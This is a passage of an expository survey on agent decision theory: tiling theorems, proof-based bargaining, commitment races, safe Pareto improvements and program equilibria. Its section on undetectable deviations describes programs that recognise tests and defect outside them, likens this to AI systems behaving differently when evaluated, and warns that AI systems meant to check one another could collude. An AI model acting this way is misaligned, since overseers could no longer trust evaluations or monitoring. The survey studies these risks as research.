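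The troll in Troll Bridge is unfair in the same way, because it blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Even FairBot can treat two programs differently when both would cooperate with it, if it can prove this about only one of them. These theorems therefore give little guidance when agents can read one another's code and respond to how the others reason.

The theorems' fairness condition also concerns what the agent expects, not what its environment is actually like. An agent that wrongly thinks its environment is fair may leave itself unchanged, which is enough for tiling, even while others punish it for the way it thinks. Tiling therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent does well.

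### Later tiling results

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes an artificial assumption from the earlier theorems. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions separately from other actions and assumes that their effects are known and certain to occur. But an agent can also lose control of its later decisions through ordinary actions, such as crossing a busy road. *Understanding Trust project update* explains that the new paper gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and calls this an incremental improvement. According to writing notes Demski posted in 2025 as abramdemski, the idea began with Scott Garrabrant, who suggested strengthening the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate.

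*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption behind step 3. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, so it needs more caution than a published proof. It starts from the observation that if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it can prefer a self-modifying action by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't increase the error. In the trip example, both amounts are 1.

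The proof then considers the kind of agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer studied, which faces a long series of decisions and tests hypotheses that promise rewards. According to the proof, the average error of such an agent tends to zero. In the trip example, an agent that had often packed the rope and then taken the ridge would come to expect this, so q would approach 1. Its trust would then be based on its past behavior, which is a weaker guide to a successor that faces something entirely new. An average error that tends to zero also allows occasional rounds in which the agent strictly prefers to modify itself, and one such round might be enough to change it permanently.

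The main version of the result assumes that the agent learns nothing about its choice in one situation from its choice in another. This is an awkward assumption for UDT, which grew out of problems where an agent's decisions are logically linked. The agent doesn't need this assumption if it commits to trying every combination of unmodified actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can learn the value of an irreversible modification without carrying it out, since by Fine-Grained Fairness some combination of unmodified actions is worth the same. But this method requires decisions that repeat, so an agent that acts only once can't use it.

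In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began to study trust between logical inductors, using one to represent human thought and another to represent an AI. *What comes with cheap math* explains that they start from existing results about when to defer to someone else's probabilities, and ask which kinds of AI would deserve that deference. They did most of the mathematics with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs in Lean for a computer to check. Demski hadn't read those proofs when he described the project, and he and Berns had several times found large gaps between the model's claims and what Lean had verified.

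Demski lists several gaps between the model and reality that would remain even if all the results hold up. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling prophecies. It therefore doesn't yet cover an agent whose trust in its later self affects what that later self does.

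## Do conditional commitments lead to good bargains?

FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because they have little to disagree about, since mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. In bargaining, there are usually many outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, and they rank those outcomes differently.

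Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and both get nothing unless they accept the same split. Each accepts a split if it can prove that the other accepts it. For any split, let A be the statement that the first agent accepts it, and B the statement that the second does. Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, just as for two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both agents accept. The same argument works for every split, including 50–50, 99–1 and 1–99, so the agents provably accept all of them, but they can carry out only one.

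We could instead have each agent name a single split. It goes through the splits in some order and names the first one that it can prove the other agent names, or nothing if it finds no such proof. If both agents start with 50–50, they agree on 50–50, and if both start with 99–1, they agree on 99–1. If each starts with its own favourite, they get nothing. The level-by-level method for matches between programs shows why:

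- At level 0 everything counts as provable, so each agent names its own favourite.
- At level 1 each agent can prove only what the other named at level 0, so it names the other's favourite.
- From level 2 on, neither agent has named the same split at every lower level. No proof is available, and both agents name nothing.

An agent may also commit to refusing any split that gives it less than 60. Two such agents get nothing, even though they can read each other's code and both keep their commitments.

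### Many stable bargains

A player that can make binding commitments cannot necessarily choose among the outcomes that commitments make stable. The folk theorem for program games shows how many such outcomes there are. A player's guarantee is the most it can secure on average, whatever the other player does. If two players submit programs that can randomise, any outcome that gives each player at least its guarantee results from some program equilibrium.

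The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each player submits a program that plays its part of the chosen outcome if the other player has submitted the expected program. Otherwise, the program plays a strategy that limits the other player to that player's guarantee, so neither player gains by switching. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than its guarantee, because the player could switch to a program that secures it.

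In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each player's guarantee is 1, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the division game the guarantee is 0, so every split can be an equilibrium, even 100–0. Complete failure can be one too, because if both agents insist on all 100, both get nothing and neither can do better by giving in. If both insist on 60, each is playing its part in a different equilibrium, the one where it gets 60 and the other agent gets 40. Their demands together are not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by accepting 40.

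In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld tells Filan that it is unclear how a program should treat small departures from full cooperation, such as a partner that defects 5% of the time. A bargaining program faces the same question when its partner asks for 55 instead of the expected 50.

### Racing to commit

If many outcomes are stable, an agent may try to choose one by committing before the other agent does. Suppose each agent can either insist on 60 or settle. An agent that settles accepts 40 if the other insists and 50 if the other also settles. In each pair of payoffs, the agent's own is listed first.

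| | Other insists | Other settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent insists** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Agent settles** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If q is the agent's probability that the other will settle, insisting is worth 60q and settling is worth 40 + 10q. Insisting is better when q is above 0.8. An agent that is 90% sure the other will settle expects 54 from insisting and 49 from settling, so it insists. If both agents are 90% sure, both insist and get nothing.

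Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that consequentialists have a strong incentive to commit early. He uses the term for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects them to work, and gives in to credible threats from others. If it learns that the other side has already insisted on 60, it takes the remaining 40. The other side can foresee this, so an agent known to check for others' commitments before making its own gives them a reason to demand 60.

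One agent is ahead of another in the order of commitments if the second learns of the first's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. An agent can learn of a commitment by reasoning about the other's program, without receiving any message, so thinking longer can put an agent behind. Kokotajlo notes that adopting updateless decision theory (UDT) is like making many commitments at once. Agents may therefore be tempted to adopt it before they have thought enough about what they are committing to.

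In his example of how this ends badly, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

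These rules agree when both agents value money in proportion to its amount, but not in general. Suppose the second agent's utility is the square root of the money it gets. If the first agent gets x out of 100, the Nash solution maximises x√(100 − x), which gives x ≈ 67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x/100 = √(100 − x)/10, which gives x ≈ 62. If the first agent follows the Nash rule, it can honestly regard 67 as its fair share, but if the second follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it has committed itself to punishing that demand. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet years later and go to war.

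Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to see this coming. They would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner, and so may do so before it is wise enough to see the danger. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that software can bind itself more firmly by changing its own code, and that it may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

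As a safeguard, an agent could insist on 60 but back down if the other side has made an incompatible commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains why an agent may reject this. If the other side expects the agent to back down, it can exploit the agent by demanding more, so the agent may prefer an unconditional commitment. If each agent can verify what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in their demands before either sees the conflict.

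### Does updatelessness end the race?

Soto argues that updateless agents still face the main difficulty behind commitment races. Some people expect advanced agents to avoid these races by being updateless, since an updateless agent can learn that the other side has insisted on 60 without having to give in. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about the other side can choose the best response and avoid a clash, but the other side can exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information prevents this kind of manipulation, but the agent may then insist on 60 against an opponent that does the same. An updateless agent relies on its early beliefs to decide which information to use, and these may be wrong.

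Soto argues that the agent faces the same choice even if it learns everything first and then decides what to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the other side can exploit that. If it doesn't, the agent is still relying on its early beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to new facts in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything, but restated his point that it must decide beforehand which facts may change its actions. Two agents with different early beliefs may make these decisions in ways that clash. The table above shows the same problem, because whether to insist depends entirely on q, and the two agents' values of q need not be compatible.

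Another commenter proposed being updateless about observations but not about computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it shouldn't rush into commitments. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in problems like the counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. Soto mainly worries that other agents might not adopt the same rule and could still gain from committing before they calculate. The rule doesn't stop them from exploiting how the agent responds to their commitments.

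A more promising reply is to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose an agent accepts only with probability r when its opponent insists on 60. Insisting is then worth 60r to the opponent. If r is below 5/6, this is less than the 50 the opponent would get by settling. For example, if the agent refuses a fifth of the time, an opponent that insists gets 48 on average. The agent gets 32 on average, instead of the 40 it would get by always accepting, but an opponent that knows this policy has no reason to insist, so the agent should rarely have to take this loss. One commenter on Soto's post recommended a policy of this kind for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

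This works if the opponent knows the policy before it commits. A reader of DiGiovanni's agenda suggested a similar solution, and DiGiovanni replied that the opponent may have committed because it expected a different policy. Soto adds that the opponent could punish standards of fairness that differ too much from its own. Greater intelligence might not help, because the task gets harder as the other side improves. Soto compares it to beating a copy of oneself at Go. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents will easily avoid commitment races.

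Another commenter denied that updateless agents could be in a race, since each agent's decision is already a fact and calculation only reveals it. Soto accepts that the decisions are already facts but points out that neither agent knows them yet. While an agent deliberates, it may believe that insisting makes the other side more likely to settle, for instance because the other side is simulating it, and so it may insist.

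*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by committing before it simulated the other side. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal may keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Making failure less costly

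Agents that can't be sure of agreeing may still be able to agree to make disagreement less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that, however the representatives play, leaves no player worse off than the default would and can leave some better off.

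In a variant of the same game, if both representatives insist on 60, they start a fight worth −50 to each player. The players agree beforehand to replace the fight with a harmless stand-off worth 0 to each. They also tell their representatives to treat the stand-off as if it were worth −50.

| | Other insists | Other settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Insists, original game** | −50, −50 | 60, 40 |
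| **Insists, as the representatives see the new game** | −50, −50 | 60, 40 |
| **Insists, what the players really get in the new game** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |

Settling has the same payoffs as before. The representatives see the same game as before, so they should play it the same way. The players don't know how often their representatives will clash, but each player now loses 50 less in each clash.

The instruction to treat the stand-off as a fight is essential. In the original game, a representative is indifferent between insisting and settling if the other insists 10% of the time. If both randomise at that rate, each player averages 49. If the players abolished the fight and told their representatives so, the rate that makes them indifferent would rise to 20%, and each player would average 48. Both players would be worse off even though conflict would be less harmful, because the representatives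 would insist more often. With the instruction, they still insist 10% of the time, and the average rises to 49.5.

The players need to assume that representatives play equivalent games in equivalent ways, but they don't need to assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives ignore any option that is always worse than another. They show that finding safe Pareto improvements is NP-complete under specific assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known efficient method works for every game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group will play and can't tell which equilibrium would result.

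The improvement is only certain relative to the default. Oesterheld himself has asked why players would compare the new instructions with the default ones when they could give their representatives other instructions altogether. For example, a player might agree to the harmless stand-off and then tell its representative to insist more often, which would give the other player reason to reject the arrangement. DiGiovanni compares this to how insurance can encourage people to take risks, and says it is still unclear exactly what a player should have to promise about its demands before others join in.

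### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who assign probabilities to what the others will do. In their Scheduling Game, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot. Otherwise, each person gets a payoff of 0.

| Time of the meeting | First player gets | Second player gets |
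| --- | --- | --- |
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |

Each player may expect the other's program to demand its favourite slot but give way to a program that never yields. The best reply is then to submit a program that never yields. If both players do this, one program always chooses slot 1, the other always chooses slot 2, and the meeting doesn't happen. Each player's choice is the best one given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium.

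Their remedy is a program that plays its default strategy unless it can improve on a failure:

```
def Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent isn't a renegotiation program:
        return default(opponent)
    outcome = result of the two defaults
              playing each other
    if both programs map outcome to
       the same improvement:
        return my part of that improvement
    return my part of outcome
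```

If both programs replace any failed meeting with a meeting in slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. When the defaults already agree on a slot, the programs keep that slot.

A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers some renegotiation program to its default if two conditions hold. First, players who expect the same payoff either way choose to renegotiate. Second, players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that if two programs don't agree on an improvement, the opponent responds to the renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to the default. Renegotiating then helps a player if the programs agree and otherwise leaves its payoff unchanged.

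This still leaves open which improvement to propose. After a failed meeting, the first player could propose slot 1 and the second slot 2, and the renegotiation would fail too. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem. They use the lowest payoff that each player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Here that is 1 for each player, which is what slot 3 provides. Under assumptions similar to those above, every player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as these payoffs. In slot 3, the second player gets no more than it would by conceding slot 1, so the first player can offer slot 3 as a fallback without giving the second a reason to hold out. The same is true with the players reversed.

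The guarantee can be weak. When two agents divide 100 and any split is possible, the lowest payoff each can get from an efficient split is 0. The result then protects them from a fight in which each would lose 50, but it doesn't guarantee either of them any of the 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no better guarantee is possible in general, because some beliefs lead players to get no more than these minimum payoffs even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

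The result depends largely on the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. DiGiovanni's later agenda describes how this assumption could fail. An agent that worries about being exploited may base its demands on rough indicators of what the other side is like. If one of these is a willingness to renegotiate, the agent would demand more from those that use the safer programs. The model also has both players submit their programs at the same time, so it doesn't cover an agent that has already won a commitment race.

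### What if nobody can see a deviation?

A conditional commitment can influence another player only if breaking it changes something the other player can detect. Duclaux and colleagues study this by giving each program a belief about its opponent's program instead of that program's full text. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any move, the player can substitute a program that looks the same to its opponent and makes that move.

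If both players have undetectable deviations, then by the theorem the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria. Suppose an equilibrium produced some other outcome. At least one player could then do better by changing its move while the other's move stayed the same. That player could switch to a program that makes the better move but looks the same to its opponent. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before and respond in the same way, so the player would gain, which is impossible in equilibrium. Conversely, programs that always make the same move can produce any pure Nash equilibrium.

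In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. In the game of insisting on 60 or settling, the two unequal splits remain, but the even split disappears because either player would gain by secretly switching to insisting. So the players lose the outcome that conditional commitments had made possible and still have to decide which of them gets 60.

Inspection has to reveal the behaviour that matters, though not the whole program. If one player can only test the other's program on certain inputs, a program that recognises the tests can cooperate on those and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to AI systems that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain, and also increased cooperation in simulated populations where more successful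 programs spread. They regard this increased cooperation as a possible danger, because the programs might be AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

### Norms without communication

Critch has suggested that agents might share norms even if they never communicate, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Stories about bargains between such agents usually have each side simulate the other, including the other's simulation of the first, and so on. Critch thinks arguments would be more efficient than simulations, because an argument can refer to itself without an endless regress. His model is Payor's lemma, by which agents cooperate once they can verify that they would cooperate if their cooperation were provable. Similarly, an agent might follow a norm if it can verify that agents who reflect on the norm in this way would follow it.

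Critch expects such reasoning to support general norms more readily than deals between particular pairs of agents. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilisation's planet. He thinks moral philosophy already attempts something roughly like this search for self-supporting norms.

The theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a player can change its own program while the other player's stays the same. Critch's agents are supposed to reach the same conclusion as each other because they reason in similar ways, as two copies do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But this limits who can take part. One reader objected that without simulations, an agent can cooperate only with others whose choices are already linked to its own, and that there may be few of these. Payor's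 lemma also requires a proof that each agent follows the relevant rule. Two FairBots can prove this from each other's code, but a distant civilisation would have to guess whether the other agent follows the rule.

Another reader pointed out that an agent much stronger than everyone else has little to gain from a shared norm. Such an agent may be unsure how it ranks, though, and may therefore be more cautious. Critch notes that people often break the norms he describes, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

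The lemma also applies equally to good and bad norms, so agents can't use it to decide which norm to adopt. Critch answers that simple and widely acceptable norms stand out, so agents that reason separately may settle on the same ones. This is more plausible for a ban on invading other planets than for the division of 100. Both of Kokotajlo's AI systems could endorse a norm against bullying and still disagree about whether it forbids a demand for 65.
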